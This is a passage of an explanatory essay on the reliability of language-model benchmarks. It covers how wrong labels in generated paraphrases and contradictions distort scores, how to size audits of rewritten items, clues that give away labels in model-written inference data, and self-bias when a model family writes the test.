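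Sometimes the effect is far larger. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts repaired 29 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark and removed one. These changes raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61% to 87%. A reader who saw only the original score could easily have concluded that the model was mediocre at this kind of physics.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a test in which a model chooses the meaning of a word in context, changing 211 labels and removing 56 items. The best models now score about 95%, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. With differences that small, the remaining label errors could determine which family ranks first, particularly if one family makes more of the same mistakes as the answer key.

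### Consistency rewards models that never change their answer

Wrong labels affect consistency differently, because this score compares a model's two answers with each other. Suppose a share $d$ of the pairs labeled as paraphrases have different correct answers. A perfect model changes its answer on those pairs and is marked inconsistent, so it scores $1-d$, while a model that never changes its answer scores 1.

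In the clinical-trial competition, Concordia's model rarely changed its answer and had a corrected consistency of 0.958. A perfect model scores lower than that if the true answers differ within more than 4.2% of the 4,136 pairs, or about 174 pairs. That happens if a fifth of the 912 contradictions of false originals are actually true.

Models that never change their answer also turn up in ordinary multiple-choice tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Riccardo Lunardi and three colleagues, compares 34 models on six sets of four-option questions. Four of the small models have the same accuracy as one another on every set: 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%. They probably choose the same option every time. This would help explain why, among the smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues.

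Wrong labels distort faithfulness in the opposite way. If some of the "contradictions" leave the correct answer unchanged, a perfect model's score drops by their share of the pairs, while a model that always changes its answer still gets full marks. Faithfulness is also scored on relatively few pairs, so a low error rate across the whole set can hide a high one among those pairs. In NLI4CT-P, 43 wrong labels would be less than 1% of the 5,000 rewrites, but 5% of the roughly 864 pairs that count towards faithfulness.

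*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) gives an extreme example from medicine. It simulates a disease that 10% of patients have, and a language model that finds every case but also labels 10% of the healthy patients as ill. Out of 100 patients, 10 are ill and 9 healthy patients are wrongly labeled ill. A perfect diagnostic model finds the 10 real cases, but by these labels it appears to have found only 10 out of 19, or 53%.

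### Did faulty paraphrases lower the scores of 34 models?

Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question and found that models did worse on them than on the originals. (The paper gives a total of 53,966 questions, but the counts for the six sets add up to 52,966.) They conclude that models struggle with changes of wording. But the same drop would appear if some of the paraphrases had changed the meaning of the question.

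If a share $d$ of the paraphrases have a different correct answer but keep the original label, measured accuracy falls by $d(a-s)$ even for a model that isn't sensitive to wording. Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on the originals, and $s$ is how often it picks the original answer when that answer is no longer correct. The 34 models average about 58.5% on the originals. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, $s$ is about 14%, and each 1% of faulty paraphrases lowers measured accuracy by about 0.45 points.

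On the paraphrases the models average 54%. The paper doesn't specify how it computed this average, and that matters a great deal:

| How the averages treat the six sets | Originals | Paraphrases | Drop | Faulty share that would explain all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every set counts equally | 58.5% | 54% | 4.5 points | 10% |
| Every question counts equally | 54.7% | 54% | 0.7 points | 2% |

A 10% rate of faulty paraphrases seems too high for a plain request to GPT-4o mini, although a few of the rules that Chataigner and colleagues gave larger models produced similar rates. A 2% rate is quite plausible. So most of the drop is probably real under the first reading, but bad paraphrases could explain all of it under the second.

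The paper also counts how many models did worse on paraphrases. For MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, it counts 28 of the 34. A model is included if its original score is above the range of its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of paraphrases and originals. With around 14,000 questions, the mixture scores would differ from one another by only a fraction of a point, so a drop of half a point is enough for a model to be included. If 1% of the paraphrases were faulty, that would cause such a drop for an accurate model.

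Lunardi and colleagues didn't have people check the paraphrases, and list manual checks as future work. Their evidence that the paraphrases are good comes from how the tested models answered them. Models gave a wider variety of answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but they would do that with faulty paraphrases too. They were also equally accurate on the first and fifth paraphrases, which suggests only that the fifth is no worse than the first.

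Averaged over the models, 15–30% of questions got more than one answer across the original and its five paraphrases. Even a perfect model would give more than one answer whenever at least one paraphrase is faulty. If a share $d$ of paraphrases is faulty and the faults are independent, the probability of this is $1-(1-d)^5$, which is 14% at $d$ = 3% and 30% at $d$ = 7%. The real share of faulty paraphrases is probably lower than these values of $d$, since weak models also change their answers for many other reasons.

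The most reliable finding is that the models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every set. Label errors unrelated to the models being tested shrink the gaps between scores without reordering the models, so this result doesn't depend much on the quality of the paraphrases. To find out how much of the drop is real, someone could read a few hundred of the questions that the strongest models answered correctly in the original but not in the paraphrase.

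### Groups in which every answer must be right

Wrong labels lower scores more when a metric, such as contrast consistency, requires every answer in a group to be right. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model scores 0.95⁴, or about 81%, on groups of four.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind. Its test set has 136 families of easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each family has a seed question and three variants. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each question in a family four times. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this score.

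The repetition doesn't increase the effect of wrong labels on the score, because a perfect model fails a mislabelled question every time. But the grouping does increase it. If 3.8% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect model would score about 86%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, so at most 7.6% of the families can contain a wrong label, unless the model gave the same wrong answers as the key. Wrong labels therefore explain at most 7.6 of the 14.2 points that the top five models are missing on average, and the other 6.6 points or more are real failures.

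Inconsistent answers are further evidence of real failures. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A wrong label wouldn't cause such mixed results in a model that can reliably answer the question, though an ambiguous question might. Nearly all of Astra's errors, however, were on questions it failed every time, and both wrong labels and real blind spots would produce that pattern.

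### How the variants were made and checked

The variants of a seed rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The correct answer can change too, so a variant doesn't simply inherit its label. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families of five questions and reduced them in three steps:

1. Four people answered each seed question. If fewer than three got it right, the family was out, which left 251.
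2. An audit covered the seeds, the variants and the grading. It removed 115 families because the seed or at least two variants were ambiguous, had a wrong answer or were otherwise faulty.
3. The remaining 136 families each lost one variant, usually a faulty one if the audit had found any.

The audit removed 46% of the families it covered, which is a very high rate for questions meant to be easy. If it had caught 90% of the faulty families, about 13 would still be among the final 136, and a perfect model would lose 9 points. Astra's result suggests the audit caught somewhat more than 90%. The four human solvers saw only the seeds, so nobody measured how well people do on the variants.

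Later, Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and found only 3% potentially defensible. This is reassuring, but Fable was one of the tested models and saw the recorded answers during the review. Most of the failures were also on visual questions, which models are weak at.

Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four attempts. This makes the set harder, but it also favours wrong labels, because a good model "fails" a mislabelled question almost every time. Suppose that 2% of the candidates have wrong labels, that the rule keeps all of those, and that it keeps 20% of the good ones. The share of wrong labels among the questions it keeps is then:

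$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 9\%$$

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this effect in image recognition, using 103 models and 10,980 images. Images flagged as mislabelled accounted for 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models.

One variant in Humanity's First Exam deserves a second check, which Vendrow and colleagues would have given an item like it. Fifteen of the 18 models failed it, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, but they made only 11 errors on the other three questions in its family. The label could still be right, since the variant passed the manual audit and the models may share a weakness.

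### One error, many copies

Some wrong labels pass from one evaluation set to the next. In one physics problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the correct answer for the distance the prey travels is 209.1 metres. The recorded answer became 198.7 when a language model added more answer options for an evaluation set called MMLU-Pro. A later set, JudgeBench, paired two solutions to the problem to test whether models can tell a right solution from a wrong one. Land and Bikel found that both solutions are wrong, and that the one labelled as right gives 198.7.

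RM-Bench is closer to the rewrites in NLI4CT-P. For each chat item, it had GPT-4o write a good answer, then had factual errors injected into that answer to produce a bad one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed and formatted. People verified the answers, but some of the injections had failed, leaving pairs in which one answer was labeled better even though both had the same content. A wrong label on the original pair carried over to every combination of styles.

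The 32% of flagged items mentioned earlier come from the hardest chat pairs, which each contain a short good answer and a formatted bad one. Many of the short answers were too short to be useful. For one request to implement a program, the answer labeled good was a single sentence restating the task, while the answer labeled bad contained working code.

Derived sets can also have a higher error rate than their source. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates error rates for several image sets derived from ImageNet, using only images on which two different models agree. The estimates are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's.

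### How many rewrites to audit

All these formulas need an error rate, and builders usually estimate it from a small sample. As with the samples of 20 paraphrases, a clean result can be luck, and after 100 independent checks without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%. When a reviewer does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ rewrites, it is:

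$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Errors found | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 25 in 500 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

The first range is too wide for most purposes. Even if the model's mistakes are unrelated to errors in the answer key, a measured accuracy of 86% on a two-answer task would mean a true accuracy of about 88% at the low end of the range and 96% at the high end.

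The ranges also assume that each rewrite is an independent check, but three rewrites of the same statement can share a mistake. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which works like the formula for Kohli's panel of judges. With $g$ rewrites per original and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ rewrites are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

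Suppose a reviewer checks 300 rewrites, three for each of 100 originals, and finds no errors:

| Correlation between errors | Independent checks | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a weak correlation between items in the same group matters when the groups are large. SummEdits has roughly 27 edits of each summary. If the correlation among edits of the same summary were only 0.1, its 6,348 items would provide about as much information as 1,760 independent ones.

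The same formula applies to the tested models' own mistakes. In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between mistakes within a family was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so its 544 questions estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 340 to 430 independent questions would. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they compute their margins of error.

The easiest remedy is to audit one rewrite from each of 300 originals instead of all three from 100. The reviewer has to read more trial reports but learns more about the error rate. It is still worth separately auditing all three rewrites of a few originals, because this shows how strongly the errors are correlated.

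## Do correctly labelled rewrites test models as well as human-written ones?

An evaluation set whose labels pass an audit can still be a poor test, for instance because the items are too easy or their wording reveals the answer.

### Two recreated reading tests

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA, a reading test about negation, and DROP, a reading test about quantities. For CondaQA, the model wrote a new question about each Wikipedia passage and edited the passage in three ways. The paraphrase edit drops the negating words but keeps the meaning, the affirmative edit undoes the negation, and the scope edit changes what the negation covers. For DROP, the model wrote questions, added a reasoning step to them (compositional edits), and changed the order of events in passages (temporal edits).

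One of the researchers judged 16 outputs of each promising prompt against the original annotation guidelines, and the team revised the prompt until all 16 were valid or progress stalled. The same researcher then judged a larger sample from the best version. In all the final prompts, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more candidates than needed and filtered them in further requests. For CondaQA questions, this filtering raised the number of valid outputs from 6 to 13 out of 16.

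| Output | First prompt, valid of 16 | Final prompt, valid of 100–115 |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 3 | 72.8% |
| CondaQA paraphrases | 12 | 96.5% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 10 | 98.2% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 0 | 88.6% |
| DROP questions | 10 | 88.7% |
| DROP compositional edits | 2 | 65.0% |
| DROP temporal edits | 14 | 86.0% |

### Did researchers prefer the model's items?

Sixteen other language researchers and doctoral students then compared human-written and model-written items side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better met the guidelines. Gill and colleagues conclude that they generally preferred the model's. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives a more mixed picture:

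| Comparisons | Preferred the model's | Preferred the human's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 188 | 56 | 50 | 82 |
| The 120 in which two judges found the model's item valid | 49 | 15 | 56 |

(The counts treat one published figure, 20.0%, as a misprint for 29.0%, because its row otherwise adds up to only 91%.)

The clear preference appears only in the second row, which excludes the model's faulty items but keeps the human writers' faulty ones. Across all comparisons, the model's items and the human-written ones did about equally well. The sixteen researchers also rated 75% of the model's items and 73% of the human-written ones as valid.

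They accepted 65% of the model's scope edits and 78% of its compositional edits, while the person who had judged validity until then accepted 87% and 53%. The validity rates in the first table therefore depend a lot on one person's reading of the guidelines.

### How much easier were the model's items?

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only the generated items that their own judge had found valid. Crowd workers answered each item three times, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two answers agreed. They then tested five models on both versions of each test. Each cell in the table gives the score on human-written items, then the score on model-written ones. The score for DROP questions is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the recorded one.

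| Model | CondaQA questions | CondaQA, all four passages right | DROP questions | DROP, question and its edit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
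| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

Most scores are higher on the model-written items, but the gap on DROP is misleadingly large because the human-written sample was unusually hard, for reasons Gill and colleagues couldn't identify. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones.

The gap may also be wider because crowd workers' answers were used to remove disputed items from the generated sets, while the human-written items kept the labels from their original datasets. Wrong or disputed labels lower scores, so the generated sets may look easier partly because they have fewer of these labels.

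Gill and colleagues also warn that generated items can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. GPT-4o moved from last place to first on CondaQA questions, but the five models ranked in the same order on both versions of the DROP questions. The CondaQA comparison has only 59 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The models also weren't all scored on the same number of questions, since GPT-4o's 69.8% fits 30 correct answers out of 43 and o3-mini's 72.4% fits 42 out of 58.

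When Gill and colleagues asked about each passage in a separate chat, GPT-4o rose from last to second on the human-written questions, and Qwen rose from last to first on the generated ones. Llama's large drop on the four-passage score also disappeared (27.9 and 27.3). Because the models' ranking changes with the chat format, it is weak evidence about the effect of who wrote the questions.

Other work supports the finding on difficulty more than the one on rankings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, also reports consistently different scores on human and synthetic questions and suggests that synthetic ones may understate difficulty. It used only one simple generation method, and the questions differed in length. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) had language models write documents to fit library subject labels and compared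 the results with real books and catalogue records. Rankings carried over to the natural text more reliably than absolute scores.

### Why following the guidelines can make items easier

Under CondaQA's guidelines, a question should be about an implication of the negated statement. One passage describes a star that is more than one degree from the south celestial pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer it, a reader has to combine the star's position with its faintness. GPT-4 Turbo's question is whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which a reader can answer from "barely visible on a clear night" alone.

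Both questions follow the guidelines, but the human-written one adds complications that nobody requested. Human-written questions averaged 27 words, and generated ones averaged 18. When people judge only whether an item meets the guidelines, they give no credit for such complications and may count them as flaws.

The filters may have made the items easier too. A model had to confirm that each candidate met the requirements, which favours questions that models can easily understand. Tang and Qu found a similar effect when models validated sentence pairs. Gill and colleagues suspect that splitting the task into small, checkable steps made the items more valid but less difficult.

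But some of the difficulty of human-written questions isn't worth preserving. One DROP question asks "How many yards did Rivers complete?" about a football match report that mentions only his touchdown passes. A model may get this wrong because the question is loosely worded.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the questions and the edits in this study, so we can't tell from the scores how much easier the edits alone would make existing items. In NLI4CT-P, experts wrote the originals, and the model still needs the same part of the trial report to judge a paraphrase. The Lisbon team's model made slightly more errors on paraphrases than on originals. Contradictions are probably more likely to be too easy, because the generator can choose an obviously false detail.

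### Statements that give away their own label

Another way to find weak items is to give a classifier the statements without their premises, as Kaushik and colleagues did with SNLI. If the classifier does better than guessing, it must be using clues in the writing.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, used this test on model-written versions of SNLI. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. For each premise, a photo caption, the models wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A classifier trained only on the statements chose the right label 72% of the time for the human-written set and 86–96% of the time for the three model-written sets, compared with about 33% for guessing.

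Wrong labels don't explain the result for GPT-4. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. They agreed with all 100 of the GPT-4 contradictions they checked.

The clues came mainly from repetition. An easy way to contradict a caption is to have the people do something else, and GPT-4 kept choosing the same activity. It wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. To find such words, Proebsting and Poliak computed the share of statements containing a word $w$ that have the label $l$:

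$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

Of the GPT-4 examples that contain "swimming", 92% are labelled "contradiction", and the word appears in roughly a third of GPT-4's 44,500 contradictions. The human writers of SNLI also contradicted premises by naming a different activity, but their most common give-away word, "sleeping", appears in only about 3% of their contradictions. SNLI had many writers, who didn't all think of the same activity, while GPT-4 processed each premise separately, with no record of the activities it had already used.

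Cegin and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's paraphrases were more varied than those written by crowd workers seems to conflict with this, but they asked for many versions of the same few sentences. A model can vary its wording well within one request and still repeat the same idea across thousands of separate requests.

### What a clue could be worth in NLI4CT-P

If one prompt produces all the contradictions in a set, anything typical of that prompt's output becomes a clue to the label. In NLI4CT-P, all 1,776 ordinary and numerical contradictions have the label "contradiction". Imagine a program that never sees a trial report but recognises these items by their style. It answers "contradiction" to them and "entailment" to everything else:

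- Its F1 on the originals is 0.67, the score for always answering "entailment".
- Its faithfulness is 1, because it accepts every true original and rejects every contradiction of one.
- Its corrected consistency is 3,224/4,136, or 0.78, because it changes its answer only on the 912 contradictions of false originals.

The hypothetical classifier's faithfulness and consistency average 0.89, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4. No real classifier would recognise every contradiction, but the example shows how much a model could raise the two scores by using a clue that has nothing to do with clinical trials.

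The clue helps a tested model only if the model has learned it, and models that haven't trained on similar items may not use it. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, four newer models saw 279 statements with an irrelevant premise and correctly answered "neutral" to essentially all of them. But several teams in the clinical-trial competition trained on rewrites they had made themselves, and clues can carry over between sets. Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier on only the statements in human-written SNLI, and it scored 88% on GPT-4's statements, compared with 72% on SNLI's own.

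### Can builders remove the clues?

Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and didn't filter the output, so their figures apply to sets built with little care. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests two styles of model-written item. One imitates MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text, and the other is written to avoid known cues. A statement-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 54.3% on MNLI itself, 65.5% on the imitations and 41.9% on the items written to avoid cues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in the MNLI-style set and in none of those in the other set.

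The labels of the cue-free items were therefore harder to predict than those of the human-written ones, at least for this classifier. But a classifier trained on MNLI has learned MNLI's clues and could miss a new pattern in the generator's output, such as the swimming pool. To find such patterns, a builder has to train the classifier on part of the new set and test it on the rest.

The same problem affects a more favourable result for generated text. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis on checking scientific claims, tested a classifier that saw only the claims. The classifier did well when trained on SciFact, whose negations were written by hand, but was close to random on SciFact when trained on machine-generated claims. The human negations clearly contained clues. The generated claims may have had fewer clues, or they may have had different ones that were useless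 on SciFact, a possibility the thesis also raises.

Balancing the labels is another remedy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has a model write a counterpart with the opposite label for each entailment and contradiction. The phrase "nobody is" almost always went with contradiction in the training data, but it goes with each label half the time in the balanced validation set. Balancing stops phrases that occur in both versions from giving away the label, but a phrase the generator adds to only one version can become a new clue.

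### Does a generator's own family have an advantage?

A model might also find text easier if it, or a close relative, wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this for seven models. They compared each model's accuracy $a$ with the average accuracy $\bar a$ of a group of reference models, first on the test the model had written and then on a human-written one:

$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}$$

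If the reference models average 60% on both tests and a model scores 66% on its own test but 60% on the human one, its self-bias is 0.1. The average over the seven models was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then estimated three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
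| It writes about topics it is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| It writes in a familiar style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The style estimate is the most relevant to paraphrases, because each model reworded human-written questions that kept their human labels. At an average accuracy of 60%, the estimated advantage is about 1.2 points in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding.

Wrong labels matter more. Inheriting a label from the original doesn't remove the risk of a wrong label, because a model related to the generator may overlook the same faulty rewrites.

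This may explain why several later studies found little family advantage. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removed items with suspected wrong answers before comparing families. On the computer science questions, GPT models did 2.6 points better on their own family's items than on others, while Claude did 9.1 points worse. Zheng and colleagues note that a family may simply write harder items. *DevBench* (2026), which adjusts for the generator and the tested model, reports a small, statistically insignificant advantage on programming tasks. *MultivationBench* (2026) reports that models from the generator's families were stronger overall but had no extra advantage on the model-written tasks. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on GPT-4o's items, although this alone can't rule out a smaller advantage for GPT models.

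*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) has the most direct test of rewrites. Kimi 2.5 wrote its patient records from a fixed set of facts, and GPT-5.3 then wrote new versions from the same facts. If Kimi models had benefited from a familiar style in the original records, their scores should have fallen relative to other models' on the new ones. Every model did worse at finding information in the new records, but the ranking barely changed.

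In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but the gap varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest. Its overall score of 50.3 put it in second place, but without its family's tasks it was level with the third-placed model. Two other models did about 19 points worse on their own families' tasks, so differences in task difficulty, or chance, may explain some of these gaps.

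Gill and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. On CondaQA questions, switching to GPT-4 Turbo's items raised the three OpenAI models' scores by an average of 9 points and the other two models' scores by an average of 3. On DROP questions, the switch raised both groups' average scores by about 21 points.

The language of a model-written test can also affect how much it favours the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation tests. When each model also judged the translations, it ranked itself first on average across four less widely used languages, including Bemba and Aymara. Scoring the translations with an independent program instead reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias from writing the test was close to zero for texts written in English. The models wrote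 more repetitively in the other languages, and choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias.

### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce self-bias in their mathematics tests. Having models paraphrase one another's questions, share topics and correct one another's labels lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests from several generators lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the less biased tests lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

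Self-bias fell to about 0.03 with three generators, each of which wrote a third of the items, and to below 0.01 with seven. Much of this drop is dilution, because each model wrote a smaller share of the items. A tested model could still be at a disadvantage if no model from its family wrote any of them.

Using several generators can also create a new clue if they don't contribute equally to each label. If one model writes the paraphrases and another writes the contradictions, a classifier can tell them apart just by recognising the writer. Bommarito avoids this in a subset of 18,345 documents by giving 15 models the same specifications, so that knowing the writer barely helps to predict the subject label. Builders of rewrites can do the same by having every generator write both paraphrases and contradictions of the same originals. If they also record which model wrote each item, they can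 recompute the ranking without any one model family's items, as *DynamicMCPBench* does.
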